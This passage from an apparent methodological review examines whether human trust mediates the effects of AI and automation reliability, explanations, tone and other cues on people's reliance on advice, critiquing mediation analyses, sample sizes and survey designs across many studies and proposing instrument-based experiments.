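A small study that finds no significant indirect effect is weak evidence that trust plays no part. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that both paths are medium-sized and a 50% chance that there is no indirect effect. With 32 people, she would get a non-significant result 71% of the time if both paths were medium-sized and about 95% of the time if there were no effect. A non-significant result would therefore lower the probability that the effect exists only from 50% to 0.71/(0.71 + 0.95), or 43%. With 74 people, the probability would fall to about 17%.

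A nonsignificant result is better evidence that an effect is small or absent when the sample is large. Yazan and colleagues found no significant indirect effect of warmth on reliance, with a standardized 95% interval from −0.057 to 0.033, so if their model is right, any indirect effect was small. A study of 32 people would usually produce an interval several times as wide, which could include both zero and a substantial effect.

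Significant results from small studies have the opposite problem. In the imagined experiment with only 32 people, *b* would have a standard error of about 0.025, so an estimate would have to reach 0.05 to be significant. The true value is 0.04, so every study that found a significant positive *b* would overestimate it. If researchers published only significant indirect effects, readers would see these averages:

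| Participants | Chance of a significant indirect effect | Average significant estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 28% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 59% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Selecting only significant results can even hide the effect of measurement error. With 64 people per study and ratings that are 70% reliable, the indirect effect would average 0.056 across all studies, but about 0.09 across the significant ones.

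Selective reporting can happen within a study too. Maxwell, Kelley and Rausch (2008) point out that even when each test has low power, a researcher who runs many tests is likely to find something significant. A study of AI advice might include three trust scores and three measures of reliance, which gives nine possible indirect effects. If each had a 28% chance of being significant and the results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 95%. Results from the same people are related, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 28%.

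Different studies would then tend to report different significant results, so the literature would seem to contradict itself even if the true effects were the same everywhere. Maxwell and colleagues describe this pattern in psychology generally, so its extent in research on trust in AI is uncertain. A researcher can prevent it in her own study by choosing one trust score and one measure of reliance before collecting the data, and by reporting the other eight results whether or not they are significant.

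## What happened in experiments that changed how reliable the system was?

Experiments that change how often a system is right come closest to varying trustworthiness itself. Researchers can assign reliability at random, so they can establish its total effect on reliance fairly easily. Showing that trust mediates this effect is much harder, and the experimental results are mixed.

### Alarms in a simulated chemical plant

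Some early studies of alarms cast doubt on trust as a mediator. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, had 56 people check containers in a simulated chemical plant while working on another task. When a red light warned that a container's contents might be faulty, they decided whether to repair it. In different groups, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of these alarms were true. Participants had no other way to check a container, but they had learned how reliable the alarm was in a practice round with feedback. They rated their trust before the block of decisions that the researchers analysed, which is the right order for testing mediation.

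People responded to more alarms when more of them were true, and the groups with 70% and 90% true alarms responded to over 90% of them. But trust was lowest in the group with 50% true alarms and higher at both extremes. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the trust ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarm was. An alarm that is false nine times out of ten is quite predictable, and people can safely ignore it.

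Their mediation analysis used each person's own estimate of the alarm's reliability as the cause, and it found no mediation by trust. These estimates had a correlation of .65 with response rates and .30 with trust, while trust had a correlation of .35 with response rates. From these figures, the standardized path from trust to responding is:

*b* = (0.35 − 0.30 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.17

The indirect effect is 0.30 × 0.17, or about 0.05, out of a total effect of 0.65. The 95% interval for *b* runs from about −0.04 to 0.38, so trust may have had some influence, but most of the effect did not go through the trust ratings.

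The scoring rules help to explain why. Participants gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one. If 70% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them gains 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 points per alarm on average, and someone who ignores them all loses the same amount. Leaving aside the time that repairs took from the other task, responding gains points on average whenever an alarm is more likely to be true than false, so participants needed to know only the percentage, whatever they felt about the system. Response rates did rise sharply between the 50% and 70% groups.

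This was also an unusually strict test, because the model included people's estimates of the alarm's reliability, which are a measure of perceived trustworthiness. The analysis therefore tested whether trust had any effect beyond that of those estimates. Most mediation studies leave perceived trustworthiness out of the model, so they can attribute to trust an effect that really comes from people's knowledge of how often the system is right.

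Wiczorek and Manzey also cite a 2009 study in which Bustamante used structural equation models and found little evidence that trust mediated the effects of an alarm's characteristics on people's responses.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

The two best-known mediation studies in this field are usually cited on opposite sides of the debate. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2015), 44 people operated a flight simulator and responded to a signalling system. Each person used the system at 90% and at 60% reliability, the same levels as in the imagined experiment. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others.

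Participants rated their trust halfway through the session, so that the rating came before later decisions. The order mattered because several recent studies that took it into account had failed to find mediation, as Chancey (2013) notes in a master's thesis on the same experiment.

In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) had 32 people supervise a simulated swarm of drones searching for targets. The swarm recommended whether to collect each possible target, and the researchers varied how reliable these recommendations were.

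| | Signalling system (2015) | Drone swarm (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Following the system | Trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on the agreement rate | Trust significantly mediated the effect of reliability on the reliance rate |
| Speed | Trust did not mediate the effect of reliability on reaction time | Reliability had no significant effect on response time |
| Conclusion | Researchers should be cautious about treating trust as the main mediator | Trust is more than a by-product of the interaction |

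The two studies agree about what people chose to do. Chancey and colleagues warned against assuming that trust is the *main* link between a system and people's responses, while Hussein and colleagues argued against the view that trust has no predictive value. Both are right if trust mediates part of the effect.

The 2015 study's conclusion is more sceptical partly because the study tested more relationships. Trust did not mediate the effect of the type of error on either agreement or reaction time. But each person experienced only one type of error, so if the groups were equal, each had 22 people. With groups that small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if the difference was about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust.

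Reaction time is also a doubtful measure of reliance, because people may reject advice from a system they distrust as quickly as they accept advice from one they trust.

The 2015 study and the drone study both make it plausible that trust influenced reliance, but they leave the size of that influence uncertain. Agreement can rise with a system's accuracy even when people ignore the system, which may explain part of the direct effect in the 2015 study. Both samples were small, so statistically significant estimates are likely to be too large. The drone study's within-subject analysis rules out stable differences in people's readiness to trust as an explanation, but in both studies, noticing errors could have affected trust and reliance separately.

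### Why better systems can lead people to accept more errors

In the drone study, higher reliability raised the rate of correct acceptances but lowered the rate of correct rejections. A favourable opinion of the swarm as a whole could explain this, because it would lead people to accept good and bad recommendations alike. People who judged each recommendation on its merits would have no obvious reason to catch fewer of the better swarm's mistakes.

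They may also have checked less because checks rarely found errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) describe another swarm experiment, with 70% and 90% reliability. People with the more reliable swarm reported more trust, accepted more recommendations without verifying them and accepted more wrong ones. If each check takes ten seconds and three recommendations in ten are wrong, finding an error takes about 33 seconds on average. If only one in ten is wrong, it takes 100 seconds. Someone could therefore check the more reliable system less to save time, even if she would give both systems the same trust rating.

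*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 study of dermatologists who received both correct and incorrect AI advice, also links trust to accepting both kinds. People with more trust corrected more of their own mistakes when the AI was right (higher relative AI reliance), but gave up more of their own correct answers when it was wrong (lower relative self-reliance). The paper reports that trust explains 24% of the variation in the first measure and 21% in the second, but its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%, so trust was a weak predictor of who would follow the advice.

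Gegoff and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A computer randomly assigned each person an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable and a display that showed its calculations in more or less detail. Participants received feedback after every mission. Those with the more reliable aid reported more trust and made more accurate decisions.

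With the less detailed display, people rejected more good advice from the aid that was 65% reliable than from the one that was 90% reliable. The more detailed display eliminated this difference, probably because it showed people which environmental factors the aid had considered and let them check its calculations. This suggests that reliability's effect on people's use of good advice depends on how easily they can judge each recommendation. But the comparisons between groups do not show how much of the effect was mediated by trust.

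### When trust might matter more

Chancey's group later proposed that trust mediates an effect only when people face a clear choice and take some risk by depending on the system. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017) tested this with 88 people, again using a flight simulator and a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable. Participants were in either a high-risk or a low-risk group. They rated the system's performance, process and purpose, which Lee and See describe as the grounds of trust.

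The study distinguished compliance with signals from reliance in the narrow sense of doing nothing while the system is silent. False alarms affected compliance but not this kind of reliance, and trust mediated the effect on compliance. This fits the idea that trust matters more when people face a clear choice, since they have to decide whether to act on a signal but can carry on with their other work when the system is silent.

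The 2015 study may have found no mediation for the type of error partly because its agreement rate combined responses to signals with responses to silence. If false alarms reduce trust in signals while misses reduce trust in silence, a combined rate could hide both effects. The 2017 study also had twice as many participants.

### When reliability changes during the task

People can change how often they follow a system while their trust ratings stay the same. Holland and colleagues analysed data from 80 online participants who judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. The task was hard because the two colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49. Participants answered, saw an aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

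The aid averaged 75% reliability in both groups, so there was little reason to expect average trust to differ. Comparing how trust changed over time is more useful. Participants rated their trust 31 times, and the ratings showed no sign that it rose in one group and fell in the other (*p* = .74).

The switch rate rose by about two percentage points per block as the aid improved and fell by about three per block as it deteriorated. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Because the change in reliability had no detectable effect on average trust, the trust ratings can hardly explain the average change in switching.

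People could have switched to the aid's answer more often when the aid was better, even if they didn't realize it was better. A better aid is right in more of the cases where it disagrees with the person, and people are probably less sure of themselves, and so more willing to switch, when they are wrong.

Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge how well they were doing, which could explain why trust did not follow reliability. But a single question asked every ten images may also have missed real changes in trust, especially if people repeated their earlier answers. The researchers recruited 139 people and removed those whose first answers were too inaccurate, so the results may not apply to people who find the task harder or pay less attention.

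In a similar earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust fell whether the automation improved or got worse, but people's accuracy still rose and fell with the automation's reliability. That study did not measure switching, so Holland and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that reliance can change without a matching change in trust.

Trust can also change without a lasting change in how people use advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify images, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some classified geometric shapes, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The second session had nine blocks of 24 images, with this pattern of reliability:

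| Blocks | Chance that each piece of advice was right |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | 90% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 6 | 45% |
| 7–9 | 90% |

Participants rated their trust and distrust after blocks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The ratings did not clearly change when reliability fell to 75%. By the end of block 6, trust had fallen and distrust had risen, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved.

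The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these changes. Its abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell, and the signs of the published coefficients would normally mean the same. But its results section, discussion and conclusion describe a fall in trust. Peters (2025), in *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, and a summary from TRR 318, the research programme that includes the study, also describe a fall. A fall is therefore the more likely finding, but anyone who wants to use the size of the effect should check it against the data.

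Participants became worse at classifying the images when the advice got worse, then recovered fully. Peters and Scharlau take this as a sign that participants went on using the advice much as before, although they trusted it less. Accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the accuracy of anyone who accepts a steady share of advice will rise and fall with the quality of that advice. Participants' own reports of how much they used the advice also returned to their initial level, which gives the interpretation some support.

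If use did recover while trust stayed low, the loss of trust had little lasting effect on behaviour. People who reported more trust on average also switched to the advice more often, but this correlation of .43 describes differences between people and is compatible with a weak effect within each person. Everyone experienced the same sequence of good and bad advice, and there was no comparison group whose advice stayed at 90%, so tiredness or familiarity could have contributed to the fall in trust.

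In an experiment with automated cars, drivers' attention to the road changed back faster after failures than their reported trust did. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 40 people used a driving simulator and reported their trust eight times per drive. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell immediately and took time to recover. Drivers also immediately started watching the road more, but watched it less again as soon as each failure ended.

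If trust had controlled how closely participants watched the road, they would have stayed more vigilant until their trust recovered. Instead, they seem to have responded directly to what the car was doing. But watching the road differs from accepting advice, and a swerving car is easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis.

### Pilots who used automation whatever its reliability

Some changes in reliability do not affect reliance. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators manage four tasks at once in a simulator. The aviators could turn on automation for any task, either on their own initiative or when prompted. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other two, and the aviators filled in the Jian trust scale after each trial.

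The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Their trust did not predict how long they used it, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they followed the prompts. The type of task mattered much more. They switched it on themselves in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking a target, but only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a heavier workload.

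Ranes and colleagues conclude that trust questionnaires alone cannot predict how aviators will use automation. That is reasonable for this simulator, but the study is a weak test of whether trust mediates the effect of reliability. With 17 people, even a correlation of .45 across people would not be statistically significant. The aviators also rated their trust after each trial, so a rating could help explain only what they did in the next trial.

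The difference in reliability may also have been hard to notice. The researchers varied it by changing how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its targets. Those changes are probably less obvious in five busy minutes than a series of wrong answers.

### A chatbot that is always right or always wrong

The most extreme recent test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In its first three experiments, students answered reasoning questions, and most of them then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. Over the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time, though the first two experiments also had a version that was right half the time. In the fifth discussion it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then adopted its answer:

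| Experiment | Feedback after each discussion | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

Students relied more on the chatbot with the better record only if they learned the correct answer after each discussion. Without feedback, the differences in reliance were not statistically significant. The first two experiments took place at different times with different students, but the third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not and found the same pattern.

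Students relied less on the AI's advice in the third experiment because the final question was one each of them had answered correctly and with high confidence, whereas in the first two experiments it was one they had been unsure about.

The third experiment also comes close to isolating the effect of a system's track record. The chatbot argued for a wrong answer on the last question regardless of how accurate it had been before, so better final advice cannot explain why students followed the previously accurate version more often (67% versus 21%). The difference must come mainly from what they had learned in the earlier discussions.

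Trust may not explain this effect. Other students had no conversation with the chatbot and saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. Among those given feedback, 25% adopted its wrong final answer if its earlier hints had been right, compared with 6% if they had been wrong. These students may simply have learned whether the hints were a good guide to the answer, much as the people in the chemical plant learned how often an alarm was true.

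In the second experiment, students without feedback noticed some difference between the two chatbot versions but followed both equally often. Either this awareness was too weak to affect their decisions, or it arose only when they answered the survey.

The experiments show that an AI's record can change reliance when people get feedback. They cannot show how much of that change was due to a change in trust, because students gave their ratings after their last decision.

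## What happened in studies of explanations, tone and other cues?

Many studies keep the quality of an AI system's advice the same and add a cue, such as an explanation, a friendly tone or an expert label. Researchers then compare how much people trust the system and how often they follow its advice with and without the cue. These studies can test whether a cue affects reliance through trust, but not whether a system's trustworthiness does.

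When researchers vary a system's reliability, people may follow the better system more because each recommendation is more convincing, or they may just happen to agree with it more often. Giving both groups identical advice rules out both possibilities. Explanations are a partial exception, because a good one may help people tell right advice from wrong.

### Warmth and tailoring that left trust unchanged

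Yazan and colleagues asked their 407 British participants about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, participants decided again.

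The assistant had the same arguments for everyone. In the warm versions it also greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis. In the tailored versions it explained its points with analogies from each person's job, studies or hobbies. The two cues varied independently, which gave four groups of about 100 people:

| Assistant | Competent trust (1 to 7) | Switched from approving to rejecting the budget | Average loss of confidence in the experts |
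|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 5.09 | 60% | 11.5 points |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.80 | 54% | 4.4 points |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.87 | 58% | 4.0 points |
| Warm, tailored | 4.79 | 56% | 8.2 points |

Participants noticed both cues. They rated the warm assistants as warmer (5.41 against 4.49 on a 7-point scale) and agreed more strongly that the tailored assistants had used their background (5.63 against 3.87). But neither cue had a detectable effect on trust or the switch rate.

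People with more competent trust relied on the assistant more, with a standardized path of 0.209 (*p* = .040). But the indirect effects through competent trust were tiny, at −0.013 for warmth and −0.021 for tailoring, and both intervals included zero. The cues barely changed competent trust (path *a*), whose average differed by at most 0.3 points between groups. In the model, one extra point of competent trust would raise a 57% chance of switching to about 64%, so a 0.3-point difference would change the switch rate by only about two percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that these two cues had little effect on reliance through trust, but it can't show how a large change in trust would affect reliance.

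Path *b* is also hard to interpret because participants rated their trust only after their second decision. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that the association does not establish trust as a mechanism. The name "competent trust" is slightly misleading, because its three items measure whether participants see the assistant as unbiased, honest and having integrity. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, that is integrity rather than ability.

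The cues did affect people's confidence in the experts. Warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant almost 8 points less persuasive. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. Trust did not mediate these effects either. The standardized direct effects were about −0.15 for each cue, and the indirect effects through trust were −0.007 and −0.006. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent and that analogies diluted its arguments, but they did not test these explanations.

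### Do explanations have opposing effects?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the hidden layer* that an explanation can expose a bad recommendation but can also make the system look competent. They showed 200 people an AI's recommendation for each of 12 cars and asked whether the car was worth more or less than $15,000. The underlying model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its inputs until it was right only half the time. They also showed 102 randomly chosen participants which features of the car had influenced the prediction. None of the participants learned the correct answers.

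After the 12 cases, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was (the study's measure of trust) and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how perceived transparency affected the number of times people gave up a right answer for wrong advice:

| Path from perceived transparency | Standardized effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|
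| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

They conclude that transparency helps people resist wrong advice, but that it also raises trust and shifts responsibility to the AI, and that these two effects outweigh the benefit.

However, all these paths start from a rating rather than from the explanation, which the researchers randomized. Seeing an explanation accounted for only about 5% of the variation in perceived transparency. It correlated .097 with trust and .105 with following wrong advice, and neither correlation is statistically significant with 200 people. Multiplying the explanation's effect on perceived transparency (0.192) by the total effect in the table gives about 0.03. The experiment therefore shows that explanations made the AI seem somewhat more transparent. The opposing paths come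 from comparing people who gave different ratings, whether or not they saw an explanation.

The order of measurement creates a further problem, because following advice may have influenced the trust ratings. If it did, the analysis could find opposing paths where none exist. Suppose perceived transparency has no relationship with following wrong advice, but both raise trust ratings, with correlations of .75 and .25. A regression of following wrong advice on transparency and trust then gives:

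*b* for trust = 0.25 / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.57

direct effect of transparency = −0.75 × 0.57 = −0.43

indirect effect through trust = 0.75 × 0.57 = +0.43

The negative direct effect appears because the regression compares people with equal trust. If two people rate the AI as equally competent but one finds it much less transparent, she must have had some other reason for her high rating, such as often following its advice. The correlations in this example are close to the study's (.774 and .263), although in the real data transparency also correlated with following wrong advice (.139). Matschak and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives, but neither included an effect of reliance on trust.

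They also found no significant path from trust or responsibility to following *right* advice, and they take this as a sign that explanations increase reliance without helping people see when it is justified. But the study counted how often people followed right and wrong advice, and people did not have equal chances to do each. With an AI that is right in six of 12 cases, someone who is right 70% of the time alone has about four chances to give up a right answer and about two to correct a wrong one. In the study, 62% of participants never corrected a wrong answer by following the AI, which left little variation to explain. The total effects of perceived transparency were almost identical, at 0.174 for following right advice and 0.173 for following wrong advice, so the evidence for a difference between the two is weak.

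### When the mediator is perceived intelligence

Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026), in *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, found significant indirect effects on people's actual choices. Their 397 British participants described an ideal partner for two tasks by dividing 100 points among sociability, attractiveness, trustworthiness and competence. In the first task, partners could earn more money if they trusted each other with it. In the second, they solved problems from an intelligence test.

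After a first attempt, each participant received one of three kinds of AI support: a recommended division of points, a recommendation with an explanation, or a "knowledge nudge", which described the traits that matter for the task without suggesting numbers. Participants then rated the AI and made their final choice, so the ratings at least came before the decision they were meant to explain.

The researchers coded the three kinds of support as 1, 2 and 3, from least to most information, and estimated these standardized effects on reliance:

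| | Trust task | Competence task |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of richer support, leaving out the mediators | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| Indirect effect through perceived intelligence | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Indirect effect through perceived social capability | −0.07 | −0.04 (not significant) |

Richer support made the AI seem more intelligent and more socially capable. People who thought it more intelligent relied on it more. In the trust task, however, people who thought it more socially capable relied on it less. Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues suggest that these two paths cancelled each other out in that task, which would explain why the kind of support had no clear overall effect there.

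The researchers measured trust but dropped it from the model because it correlated above .9 with perceived intelligence, so neither mediator is trust. Perceived intelligence is a judgement of the AI's ability, and so part of perceived trustworthiness. The result is compatible with a path through trust, but also with people acting on their judgement of the AI's ability regardless of how much they trusted it.

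The measure of reliance also differed between groups. For the two groups that saw numbers, people counted as relying on the AI if they changed their profile and the final version was very similar to the recommended one. For the nudge group, the final profile had to match the AI's ranking on at least three traits and give the most weight to the right one. As described, this second rule doesn't require people to change their profile, so it could count those who had chosen the same ranking before they saw the nudge. In the competence task, reliance was 27% with a recommendation, 33% with an explanation and 44% with a nudge, so the largest increase coincided with the change in scoring rule.

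Perceived intelligence and perceived social capability were closely related, with correlations of about .75, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. In the competence task, their simple correlations with reliance were almost equal, at .13 and .14, but the model gave a path of 0.42 for intelligence and −0.17 for social capability. An ordinary regression based on the published correlations would give about 0.06 and 0.10. The model used fewer questionnaire items and a different scale for the yes-or-no outcome, which may explain some of the gap. Still, estimates that change this much with the method are weak evidence that the two perceptions have opposite effects.

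### More reliance on wrong advice without more trust

Researchers can also vary when people see the advice. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had participants predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, while others had to answer first and could revise after seeing it. Half of each group also saw an explanation. The AI was wrong on four of the 15 cases, and participants got no feedback until the end. The analysis covered 298 people.

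Those who answered first were more likely to accept wrong advice. The coefficient was 0.46 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a 40% chance of accepting a wrong prediction to about 51%. This is surprising because an earlier experiment, cited by Spillner and colleagues, found the opposite effect. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's advice.

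Trust is an unlikely explanation for the increase. Answering first had no overall effect on trust ratings, and its effect depended on whether people saw explanations:

| | Trust when advice came at once (1 to 5) | Trust when people answered first |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Without explanations | 3.25 | 3.20 |

If trust had caused the extra reliance, reliance should have increased mainly among people who saw explanations. Spillner and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind, and acceptance of wrong advice also rose in the groups without explanations, where trust was slightly lower. However, they did not run a mediation analysis, and they measured over-reliance imprecisely, with only four wrong predictions per person. Participants also rated their trust only after the last case.

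People who trusted the AI more still tended to rely on it more. Trust ratings correlated at .25 with the agreement rate and, among those who answered first, at .25 with the switch rate. Trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in each measure. Participants who said they knew more about the subject trusted the AI more, but they did not follow it detectably more often.

### Why intended reliance is not reliance

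Trust appears to have a much stronger effect when researchers ask people whether they would rely on a system. In the financial-advice study by Kapadia and colleagues, participants read scenarios about topics such as credit card debt and emergency savings, along with advice. The advice was labelled as coming from an AI, an expert or an online community, or had no label. The expert label raised intended reliance by 0.21 standard deviations compared with no label. The label's coefficient fell to 0.01 once the statistical model included trust and participants' other judgements of the advice, a result many researchers would call full mediation.

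Kapadia and colleagues call it an association instead, because participants made all these judgements about the same piece of advice in one sitting, and a favourable first impression could have raised every answer. The researchers checked whether the pattern came only from people who rate everything highly, and found that the main relationships also held within each person. But someone who likes one piece of advice more than another may still give higher ratings to its quality, their trust in it and their willingness to follow it, without any of these causing the others.

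Rehman (2026), in *Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems*, surveyed 345 university-educated adults who used such systems. Trust had a standardized path of 0.71 to the intention to rely on them. The gap between this figure and those from recorded choices is large:

| Study | What counted as reliance | Relationship with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues | Choosing a partner profile in line with the AI's advice | .09 and .12 in the two tasks |
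| Spillner and colleagues | Agreeing with the AI; switching to its answer | .25 and .25 |
| Matschak and colleagues | Switching to right advice; switching to wrong advice | .17 and .26 |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Saying one would feel comfortable following the advice | .59, adjusted for other judgements |
| Rehman | Saying one intends to depend on the system | .71 |

The studies differ in many other ways. A handful of choices is a noisier measure than a questionnaire, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If a measure of behaviour were 50% reliable, correcting a correlation of .25 for this would raise it to about .35, still half of Rehman's figure.

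People can say they intend to follow an adviser without having to give up an answer they believe in, check a doubtful recommendation or accept a loss if the advice is wrong. They also imagine a typical case when they answer, while actual reliance depends on the particular cases in which they and the adviser disagree. A study that measures only intentions therefore misses much of the direct path.

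The experiments that recorded choices are also imperfect substitutes for real decisions. Yazan and colleagues' participants voted on an imaginary budget, and Spillner and colleagues' participants judged students they would never meet. Both studies at least required people to choose between their own first answer and the system's view, or to give an answer that could turn out wrong.

### Why a single survey can't show what came first

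Rehman's model starts with beliefs about a system, such as how reliable it is, and runs through trust to reliance intention. The analysis reports partial mediation for all four beliefs it tested:

| Belief | Direct effect | Indirect effect through trust | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.22 | 0.18 | 45% |
| Responsiveness | 0.20 | 0.16 | 44% |
| Little effort needed | 0.19 | 0.14 | 42% |
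| Better performance | 0.25 | 0.21 | 46% |

In a survey like this, nothing is randomized, so even path *a* is only a correlation. People may trust a system because they think it is reliable, or they may call it reliable because they already trust it.

Reliance could also produce the belief, since people who use a tool every day may come to see it as dependable. Rehman tested for a single factor dominating the answers, such as a tendency to give high ratings, and found none. That test can't show which belief came first, and Rehman acknowledges that a survey at one point in time limits causal conclusions.

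The path of 0.71 from trust to reliance intention equals the simple correlation between them, because nothing else in the main model can influence intention directly. If all four beliefs can also influence intention directly, the published correlations imply a path of about 0.42.

Surveys of AI literacy show that the direction of such paths can establish little. *Understanding Dual Pathways from AI Literacy to AI Reliance* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 508 people who used chatbots for health information. It distinguished cautious reliance, in which people engage critically with the answers, from thoughtless reliance, in which they accept them passively. Literacy was directly associated with more cautious reliance. But more literate users also found chatbots more transparent and trusted them more, and through this path literacy was associated with less cautious and more thoughtless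 reliance.

Xu and colleagues infer that trust can make competent users less vigilant. That is plausible, but careful users may differ from careless ones in many ways besides literacy and trust. People may also misjudge their own caution, since someone who accepts answers without thinking may not notice doing so.

Yazan and colleagues found the opposite relationship between literacy and trust. Their more literate participants reported less competent trust (path coefficient −0.135) but relied on the assistant more (0.176). The studies used different people and tasks, and Yazan and colleagues measured literacy by asking how familiar people were with terms such as "token" and "prompt", so their scores may partly reflect confidence. Still, if more literate people can report either more or less trust, a single survey is a poor basis for claiming that literacy affects reliance by raising trust.

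Surveys of existing users also leave out people who distrusted a system and stopped using it. Those who stay despite low trust probably have another strong reason, such as an employer who requires the system or a lack of alternatives. Low trust may therefore go with heavy use among current users, even if distrust drove many others away. Such a survey could miss a real effect of trust on whether people use a system at all, while shared wording and first impressions exaggerate trust's effect on what the remaining users say they intend to do.

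## Which experiments could separate the two paths better?

An experiment that randomizes only the adviser has to treat differences in trust between people as if they were random. A better experiment would also change trust at random. In the imagined experiment, the researcher could assign people to the 60% or the 90% adviser as before and then toss a second coin to decide who sees a message that makes the adviser sound trustworthy, such as praise from earlier users. The message doesn't change any of the advice. Suppose the averages are:

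| Adviser | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Trust 5, switch rate 0.40 | Trust 7, switch rate 0.42 |
| 90% | Trust 7, switch rate 0.60 | Trust 9, switch rate 0.62 |

The message raises trust by 2 points and the switch rate by 0.02. If the message affects the switch rate only through trust, *b* is 0.02 / 2 = 0.01. The better adviser also raises trust by 2 points, so its indirect effect is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 and its direct effect is 0.18. The table also shows this direct effect as the 0.18 difference in switch rates between two groups with the same average trust of 7, those who saw the message about the 60% adviser and those who saw no message about the 90% adviser.

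The ordinary regression gave a *b* of 0.04 and an indirect effect of 0.08. A general readiness to trust AI could inflate those figures but not the new ones, because people are randomly assigned to see the message or not.

Statisticians call such a message an instrument, meaning something that changes the mediator, shares no causes with the outcome and affects the outcome only through the mediator. The calculation also assumes that a one-point increase in trust has the same effect for everyone, whatever their starting level. If the effect differs between people, the experiment estimates it only for those whose trust the message changes. Praise might change the trust of people who pay little attention to the adviser's record, while accuracy changes the trust of those who watch it closely.

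Instruments also give imprecise estimates. If the researcher tried the message on only 64 people, the 95% interval for *b* would run from about −0.06 to 0.08, which includes both 0.01 and 0.04. She would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of telling those two values apart.

### Setting trust or nudging it

Two separate experiments, one showing that a better adviser raises trust and another showing that higher trust raises reliance, can fail to show that the adviser raises reliance through trust. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, explain the problem with this "causal chain" approach. Suppose the better adviser raises trust by 5 points in half the population, where each extra point of trust lowers the switch rate by 0.02. In the other half, it lowers trust by 1 point, and each extra point of trust raises the switch rate by 0.10.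 On average, the adviser raises trust by 2 points and each extra point of trust raises the switch rate by 0.04. Multiplying these averages gives an indirect effect of +0.08, but the true indirect effect is −0.10 in both halves.

They propose four designs that combine the two experiments. In terms of AI advice, these are:

| Design | What the researcher does | What it can reveal | Main assumptions |
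|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Randomizes only the adviser for some people, and both the adviser and the level of trust for the rest | The average indirect effect | Setting trust has no effect of its own, and the adviser's direct effect on each person is the same at every level of trust |
| Crossover | Gives each person one adviser, then the other, while holding trust at its first level | The average indirect effect | Setting trust has no effect of its own, and using the first adviser doesn't change behaviour with the second |
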